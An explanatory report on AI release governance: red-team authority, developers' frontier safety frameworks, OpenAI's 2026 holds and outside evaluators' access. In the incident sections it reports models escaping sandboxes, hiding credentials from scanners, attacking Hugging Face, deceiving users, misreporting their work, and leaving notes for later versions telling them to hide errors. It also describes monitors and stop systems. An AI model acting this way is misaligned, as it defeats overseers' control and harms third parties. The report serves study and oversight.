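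The expert's bias may also be unknown, as with a newly formed red team. In *Communication Breakdown*, Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010) find that a decision-maker can then do better by taking advice than by delegating, contrary to Dessein's result. In *Communication and Binary Decisions*, Malavolti, Loss and Vergé consider a yes-or-no decision and an expert with no systematic bias, and find that delegation is best whenever it can be sustained in equilibrium. A company could reasonably limit its testers to giving advice or imposing a temporary hold at first, then give them more power once it knows how they use what they have.

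All of this theory judges an arrangement by how well it serves the boss. If she bears only a quarter of the harm, the arrangement that is best for her may be bad for everyone else. Garfagnini and colleagues' results therefore favour advice only when the person receiving it cares about the full harm, which is another reason to send the report to a separate gatekeeper. Dessein finds cases in which a boss should delegate to an intermediary. Dessein (2000), a working paper of the same title, explains that the intermediary limits her loss of control but still gets useful information from the expert.

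Garfagnini and colleagues also offer some support for fixing the rule in advance. They show that a boss gains by committing, before she sees her own information, to how she will use a recommendation. She gives up some freedom to act on what she learns, but the adviser then has less reason to distort his report.

### How many people should have to approve

A veto for the red team adds one more approval to those a launch already needs. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compare organisations by how they combine the judgements of people who make mistakes. A project needs every reviewer's approval in a hierarchy, but only one approval in what they call a polyarchy. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) gives the formulas for two independent reviewers who each pass a project with probability *q*. Both pass it with probability *q*², and at least one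 does with probability *q*(2 − *q*).

Suppose that each reviewer passes 90 per cent of sound models and 30 per cent of flawed ones. With the earlier costs and one flawed model in ten, the results are:

| Approval needed | Sound models launched | Flawed models launched | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, working alone | 90% | 30% | 4.6 |
| Both of two reviewers | 81% | 9% | 3.5 |
| Either of two reviewers | 99% | 51% | 5.7 |
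| All of three reviewers | 73% | 3% | 3.7 |

The second approval is worth requiring, but the third blocks too many sound models. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) explains that a stricter consensus requirement lets through fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones. The table also leaves out the staff time that each review takes.

A company can test whether it needs both approvals by looking at the models on which the reviewers disagree, since the rule affects only those. In this example, 21 per cent of those models are flawed and launching one has an expected harm of 21, so the company should require both approvals. If fewer than about 4.5 per cent of the company's models had a serious flaw before review, the expected harm of launching after a split decision would be below 10, and one approval should be enough. An additional veto therefore suits a risky new kind of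 model better than a routine update.

Reviewers may also change their standards when they know that somebody else will check. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in an earlier version of their paper, show that each reviewer in a hierarchy should set a lower bar than one whose approval is final. In their model both bars are set to maximise the organisation's profit, but people can lower the bar too far. If each reviewer relied on the other so heavily as to pass 95 per cent of sound models and 60 per cent of flawed ones, the expected loss would be 5.1, worse than with one careful reviewer.

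### Where the calculation fails

A second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. If they always miss the same flaws and raise the same false alarms, the expected loss stays at 4.6. Testers who trained together or use the same tools will often make the same mistakes.

The AI model itself may be another cause of shared mistakes. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a game in which an evaluator tests one copy of a model and, after a launch, another copy acts in the real world. A misaligned model, one with aims its developer does not want, might behave well whenever it recognised a test. Every team would then report no problems, and multiplying their error rates would make the model look much safer than it was.

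The harm *H* is an average, and rare disasters can dominate it. An *H* of 100 could mean that a flaw has a 1 per cent chance of causing harm of 10,000 and otherwise does nothing. If that chance were 3 per cent, *H* would be 300, and the company should no longer launch after one clean report. No red team can distinguish a 1 per cent chance from a 3 per cent chance of a kind of disaster that has never happened. More elaborate models have the same weakness. Commey's, for example, takes the social cost of catastrophe as an input, so it can't rank policies until somebody supplies that number.

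One response is to try many values and see whether the decision changes. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI release, does this with costs that differ between laboratories and that nobody can observe directly, to find the range in which the developer's choice is close. In this example, holding the launch after an alarm is right for any harm *H* above 36, so people who disagree about whether *H* is 50 or 500 can still agree to hold. They will disagree about what to do after a clean report, because the right decision then changes at 250.

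Some harms have no agreed value, particularly the deaths of people who never used the product and had no say in its release. A company can avoid naming a value by stating the probability of harm at which it would refuse to launch, but the formula still implies one. If the loss from holding the launch is 10 and the company would refuse at a risk of 0.1 per cent, it values the harm at 10,000 or more. Readers can see that judgement in the calculation, but they can't tell from it whether the company had any right to make it for the people at risk.

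## What AI developers' own rules let their testers do

The five AI developers with the best-known safety rules, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, leave release decisions to senior executives. Each has published a framework for managing severe risks from its most capable models. Testers supply evidence under all five frameworks, but none gives a red team a veto. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that developers' policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards cannot manage the risks. Someone in the company still has to decide whether those conditions have been met.

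### From a finding to a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

At OpenAI, testers' findings go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. It then estimates the remaining risk and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

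A red teamer at OpenAI is therefore two steps from the decision, because the advisory group that judges the finding can only advise. In April 2025, *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reported that the framework did not name the group's members. Without their names, outsiders can't tell how many of them are also responsible for releasing products on time.

In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents. The move may have left some testers reporting to the managers whose models they test. A separate team also has a head who can take a problem to the advisory group, though specialists may do the same work just as well in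 other teams.

OpenAI's second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is meant to meet the requirements of California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, and the EU's *Code of Practice*. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that exceeds an acceptable level of risk unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. As the code requires, it documents why the remaining risk is acceptable, drawing on the advisory group's recommendations where appropriate. It also publishes details of its assessments when a model launches. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish the advisory group's recommendation, so leadership could reject it without the public finding out.

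Breaking OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework can lead to penalties under SB 53. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and advocates who monitor OpenAI's restructuring, calls the framework a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework omits the commitment to stop further development of a Critical model, and it says only that OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts. It also doesn't make the advisory group responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a deployment. OpenAI describes the two documents as complementary and says its practices sometimes go beyond the law. But testers whose advice leadership had ignored could find little in the enforceable document to support an appeal.

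### A board committee that can halt a release

A committee that does no testing holds the strongest formal power over OpenAI's releases. In October 2025, OpenAI finished restructuring its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. A non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring after obtaining 20 concessions.

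Under those terms, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the non-profit's board and may require OpenAI to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a model's release. Not For Private Gain reports that the committee was also due to receive a contractual right to approve the corporation's safety and security actions. On these matters, the corporation's directors must consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. In the earlier calculation, they must therefore count harm to everyone, including people who will never buy the product.

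The committee has used its power. Its chairman, Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that OpenAI had not resisted. On many other occasions, the committee had asked for more information before its final review, and this had also delayed a model because its release had to wait for the answers.

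Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee can delay a release, but it does not show how far the committee would go against management's wishes. The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. It also does not know how many releases the committee approved without delay, so two formal requests could reflect either restraint or weak oversight.

The committee depends on OpenAI for much of what it knows. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had its own staff. In September 2026, Kolter was the only non-profit director who did not also sit on the corporation's board, and the non-profit had until late October to appoint a second. The OpenAI Foundation has announced that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has worked on AI safety in government, is joining its board. Bret Taylor, who chairs both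 boards, said this would strengthen the committee's work. A technically skilled director should find it easier to ask the right questions, but still has to learn that there is a problem.

OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, or explained which decisions count as "safety and security", so it is unclear whether the committee can veto every major release or only some.

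### Anthropic's changed promise to pause

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, evaluators' findings went to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for compliance with the policy. These two made the decision and shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors. If a model crossed a capability threshold and the company couldn't put the required safeguards in place, it had to restrict the model or pause.

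Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and relies on roadmaps of planned safety work and on regular risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

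Anthropic's old promise to pause was close to automatic, because a test result and a missing safeguard were enough to trigger it. The new promise also depends on how far ahead the company is, which a red team cannot measure and executives have a commercial interest in judging in the company's favor. An evaluator can still show that a model is dangerous, but that finding alone no longer commits Anthropic to a pause.

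The argument for the change is that if one developer stops and its rivals carry on, the world may get an equally dangerous model from a less careful company. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that in September 2026 the leaders of the largest laboratories said publicly that AI was improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. The argument is strongest for a pause in developing new capabilities and weaker for holding back one flawed product for two weeks, since a company seldom loses its whole position in that time.

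### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Google DeepMind comes closest to the arrangement common in other industries, in which a separate gatekeeper reviews the evidence. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025, a model that reaches a dangerous capability level needs a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for its intended use. The company may not release the model generally until a corporate governance body finds the case adequate. That body is separate from the testers but is part of Google. Google DeepMind also aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety.

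Under Microsoft's February 2025 framework, the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, receive the assessment and a recommendation and make the final decision. The recommendation must include an argument that the model's benefits outweigh its remaining risk. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. It also promises to publish the model's risk classification, so outsiders can at least question the classification.

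Under Meta's framework, also from February 2025, a leadership team can approve a release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Meta promised not to release models it rated high risk and to stop developing models it rated critical. These ratings could work as rule-based stops, but people inside the company assign them, so an executive who wants to release a model can argue for a lower rating without overriding the rule.

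### How twelve frameworks scored

Most developers' rules are vague about who makes the final decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It scored each company on each criterion and gave quotations from the framework, the reasoning for the score and suggestions for improvement.

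Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. On risk governance, which includes decision-making, the median was 20 per cent and the corresponding best-practice score was 75 per cent, so companies could copy much of what they lack from one another.

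Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. They also scored companies on having an executive dedicated to managing risk, who could serve as a gatekeeper, and the median score was zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for its detailed description of a similar post, and Microsoft, G42 and Cohere scored 25 per cent for mentioning a related role. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who could check afterwards whether a launch had followed the rules.

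The study assessed what companies had promised in writing, and its authors acknowledge that practice may differ. A company could ignore a precise framework or stop launches readily despite having a vague one. They scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and scoring required subjective judgement. The scores are also dated, because Anthropic came first with a policy that it rewrote about two months later, including the part about pausing.

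Vague wording also has legal consequences. Stelling and colleagues report that SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. It would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise to "consider" a pause, and the risk of fines gives companies a reason to promise less.

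### The holds of 2026

OpenAI put its rules into practice several times in 2026:

| When | What OpenAI held | What prompted the hold |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | Staff access to a model designed for very long tasks | Unwanted actions during limited internal use |
| July | Use of its leading models in research computing clusters, where they could run code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face incident |
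| From August | Work on a new model, Astra, that did not meet stricter security requirements | Tests that could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities |
| August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | The Hugging Face incident and the Astra results |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model reached the internet during training |
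| September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests |

Reinforcement learning, the type of training that OpenAI paused in August, rewards a model for completing tasks. All but the last of these holds stopped training, testing or internal use rather than a public release.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a company asked who can say no should be able to give a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. OpenAI's record includes dates, numbers and stops it has used, but seldom a named person. The company usually writes that "we" paused something, which could mean a tester, a security engineer, the advisory group or the chief executive.

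#### The model that kept trying

The earliest of these holds began with a problem that tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company had given some employees access to a model that could work alone for long periods. For one task, the employees told it to post the results only on the company's Slack. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly on GitHub. In another task, it split a login credential into two pieces so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it.

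OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and restored limited access. It also added a monitor that can pause a session when the model seems to be getting around a restriction. The user then reviews what happened and can let the model continue, though the user may be the person most eager to see the task finished. OpenAI does not say who paused access or who decided the model was safe enough to bring back.

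#### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Not For Private Gain reports that about 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

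OpenAI staff had a chance to intervene earlier. On 27 June, its responders connected suspicious activity by agents to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. The monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on these evaluations.

A stronger right to stop the evaluation would probably have made no difference on 27 June, because the responders saw no need to stop it. They needed to understand how serious the activity was. It might have helped to have a rule that any agent caught communicating outside its sandbox must be shut down until somebody explains why it did so. Such a rule would have applied whether or not the responders were alarmed. The public record does not show whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about the earlier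 escapes. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation.

After the attack, OpenAI stopped the affected kinds of research and reviewed each workload before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a new rule for emergencies. If monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity".

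Under this rule, the activity stops unless someone can show that it is safe, so the responders do not have to show that a disaster is coming. Thiokol's engineers had wanted the burden of proof placed the same way on the night before the Challenger launch. But "expected to" is weaker than "must", and OpenAI does not explain what happens if the research team wants to continue and the security team does not. The rule also covers activity inside the company rather than product launches.

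#### Astra and the Critical threshold

The August restrictions on Astra are the clearest case of test results leading to a hold. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded from internal evaluations and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a model as Critical if it can find unknown weaknesses in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human help. OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements while it continued testing the model.

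OpenAI treats a threshold as crossed if its evaluations cannot rule that out, so the testers did not need to prove that Astra was dangerous to trigger stricter controls. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said that staff could not continue their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

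OpenAI had no finished rules for a Critical model. Not For Private Gain points out that the Preparedness Framework was supposed to specify safeguards for this level before any model reached it. OpenAI instead chose the safeguards once Astra was close to the threshold, and later classified the model as Critical without having updated the framework. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said it was rewriting the framework.

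A rule therefore started the hold, but people at OpenAI chose how much it covered and when it ended. The company had kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather "more evidence of alignment", meaning that its models behave as intended. It published no measure of how much evidence would be enough, so when it restarted the run on 28 August, outsiders could not check whether the evidence had met a standard or executives had decided they had waited long enough.

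#### A stop that takes 35 seconds

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. The monitor and the responder found the problem, but an executive probably decided to extend the stop from one training run to all the most capable models, though OpenAI has not named anyone.

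OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room that can stop a model within 35 seconds of an order. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the software running a model must get approval from Control Room before it produces an answer, and that Control Room withholds approval if somebody has stopped the task. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request until it works again. A second AI model monitors leading models during training and can order a stop without waiting for a person.

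The monitoring model can pause a training run, and few human testers at OpenAI are documented to have comparable power. The comparison is a little unfair to the human testers, because pausing a training run for an hour disrupts far less than postponing a product. During a run, a false alarm does little harm and there is little time for debate.

OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying the records of the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the monitoring raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after studying that attack, so the replay is weak evidence of how well it would detect a different one.

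### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, an AI newsletter article by thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's account. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had done. It also carried on with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

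This shows that testers' findings can stop a launch at OpenAI, but not that the testers had the power to stop it themselves. The newspaper reported that "the company" had decided not to release the model. Jain explained the decision but may not have made it. Under the Preparedness Framework, the advisory group would make a recommendation, leadership would decide, and the board committee could step in. OpenAI has not said publicly which of them acted, or whether anyone argued for a release.

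Altman said on television that the decision was part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. If so, the researchers and the executives wanted the same thing. Customers don't want a model that misreports its own work, and OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. The company also hoped to train later models from the same base, so it could keep some of the value of its work. Delay could still put OpenAI at a disadvantage, since its competitor Anthropic had just released a strong new model.

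A harder test would be a model that is popular with customers and dangerous mainly to other people. Testers would be asking executives to give up revenue to protect those people, and there is no public example of OpenAI's testers persuading executives to do that. Kolter's two formal requests for a delay may have been such cases, but outsiders don't have the details to tell.

### Safety cases before training

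On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a company continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, like those in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI regards that as an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

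*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026) describes a proposal under which several senior managers would review the safety case for each training run, and any one of them could block the run. The reviewers would include the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The run would stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alarm within a set time.

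The head of safety is the closest of these people to a tester, and a red team that persuaded him or her could stop a run even if the others disagreed. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the power was not held by one level of management. Each extra veto would block some safe runs, and it would add little if all the reviewers relied on the same safety case, written by the team that wanted to train the model. The guidelines also allow for recorded dissent, including exercises in which staff imagine that the run has failed and explain why. A red team could use that process to show the reviewers an objection that the training team had left out.

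It is unclear how a manager's veto would fit into OpenAI's older decision process, in which leadership can reject safety advice. A chief executive who can replace the head of safety has some influence over the veto even without formal power to override it.

By November, OpenAI was putting part of the proposal into practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next one. A problem found during research can therefore stop a model long before anyone has announced a launch date, when a delay is less disruptive. But the conclusions of these reviews "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. That wording does not guarantee either body a role at every stage, though OpenAI may only want to spare busy people minor questions.

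OpenAI now automates some of its red teaming by having groups of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. These models can make far more attempts than people can, and engineers can reproduce a successful escape. A report of no escapes is harder to interpret, because a model that wanted to keep an escape route might not reveal it. OpenAI has also agreed to let four outside evaluators examine its models and safeguards, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so its own staff and models will not be the only ones looking for such flaws.

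## What outside evaluators and governments can do about an AI release

Outside evaluators should find it easier than the company's own red team to advise against a release, because the developer's managers don't decide their promotions. But they still depend on the developer for access to the model, enough time to test it and, in many cases, approval of what they publish. Governments can force a company to act, though most of their current powers over AI releases either depend on the company's consent or take effect once the model is in use.

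### Advice on Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.5

In 2025 Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deception, advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, even inside the company. Apollo had given the model a goal and put it in situations where deceiving people would help achieve it. The model forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading computer worms. It sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but it considered the rate of deception too high for any use of the model.

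Anthropic published this advice when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, in the model's system card, a report on its testing. The company had itself found a related fault in early snapshots, which were too willing to follow harmful instructions, partly because staff had accidentally left out some training data. Anthropic trained the model further, ran its own tests and concluded that the final version was less inclined to deceive and worse at it. The system card reports no second assessment by Apollo.

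Apollo's objection applied to a version that Anthropic never released. The company may well have fixed the fault, but readers of the system card had to take its word for that. A retest would have needed new scenarios as well as the old ones, because a model can learn to pass a familiar test without becoming more honest. It's also unclear how much Apollo's advice mattered, because Anthropic had already seen similar behaviour and might have kept training the model anyway.

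The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 before OpenAI released it in April 2026. The institute has no legal power to hold a release, so OpenAI did not have to wait for that verification. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, used the release to criticise government testing in general.

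The unfinished check means that the institute could not vouch for the safeguards, which is a less serious problem than finding them weak. A procedural hold would have solved this by keeping GPT-5.5 off the market until the institute had tested the final version. In both cases the evaluators had not tested the version that customers would use, and a veto over an earlier version would not have changed that.

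### What Anthropic lets METR see and publish

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a model over an internet connection shortly before its release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. The tests of GPT-5 supplemented the company's own evaluations and covered deception, hacking, planning laboratory experiments, and working independently for long periods.

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without guardrails, and could read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. But METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. Under those terms, an evaluator can warn the company but needs its approval to warn anyone else.

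Anthropic announced a more generous arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The evaluators cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Embedding evaluators was the first step in chief executive Dario Amodei's September plan for slowing AI development.

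Details of the architecture are sensitive because evaluators may also work with Anthropic's competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The six evaluators also work apart from their colleagues, so METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see what they learn.

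Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. In a dispute, METR can therefore embarrass the company but cannot restore the missing passage.

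METR is the only evaluator with these rights. Anthropic has three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | A narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More internal information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can criticise publicly |
| Highest | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the middle level |

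SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, has the lowest level of access. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

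Evaluators had to bargain for these terms. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Facts about how a company trains a model can be both valuable to competitors and necessary for judging the model's risks. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

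### How much a redaction can remove

A METR report published on 5 November gives some idea of the effect redaction can have. It came from an earlier project, separate from the embedded team's work, in which METR spent about 11 weeks examining how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Anthropic supplied data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and METR interviewed its staff.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, but was very uncertain about that share. Staff had estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence because they gave these estimates casually in Slack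 polls.

Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check. In the statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

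His argument has some force, but only Anthropic and METR can check whether it applies to every deletion. The report still contained conclusions that Anthropic probably didn't welcome, and it appeared shortly before the company's planned stock market debut and less than two months after Amodei had called for a slowdown. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR had also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". An evaluator that sees both versions can tell the public that a company's account is misleading, even if it can't publish the evidence.

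### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic by giving evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies the computations inside them.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
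|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within that run; a wider test of OpenAI's monitors still needs agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a public report on released models only |
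| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire also publishes some |

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. OpenAI has a practical reason to want these claims checked. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised later versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour.

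OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It has agreed not to withhold evidence or request redactions merely because the evidence is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms that thezvi quotes.

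Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers cut a safety review short. If Apollo finds no supporting document and OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can't publish it. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm a claim and explain how that limits its conclusions, so a careful reader would learn that something was missing but not what.

Under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They will also see safety case documents, selected alignment tests and records of earlier runs. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its work.

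Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and office space. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR likewise accepts access and computing credits but no compensation. Refusing a fee removes one reason to please the developer, but an evaluator whose reputation depends on access to leading companies may still worry about being invited back, much as a military red team does.

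If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it complains first to its contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives or the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the non-profit's board that can halt a release. Transluce can also raise concerns directly with the committee, which will receive the unredacted report. The public version must leave out all results about internal-only models. This is a large gap, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

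### Whether this is what Altman promised

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the evaluators had very narrow access. Only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, she said, and none could read the company's Slack messages. She said talking to staff matters because "They tell you what you're missing."

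OpenAI chooses which of its employees may speak to Apollo, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. These rules are unlikely to reassure an employee who has a complaint about management.

The other complaint is about scope. thezvi points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and wanted to analyse internal incidents, but the agreement covers one training run. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed also see the programme as a retreat from the pledge. thezvi still welcomes the agreements as useful work by credible evaluators, except for Goodfire's part, which he thinks looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

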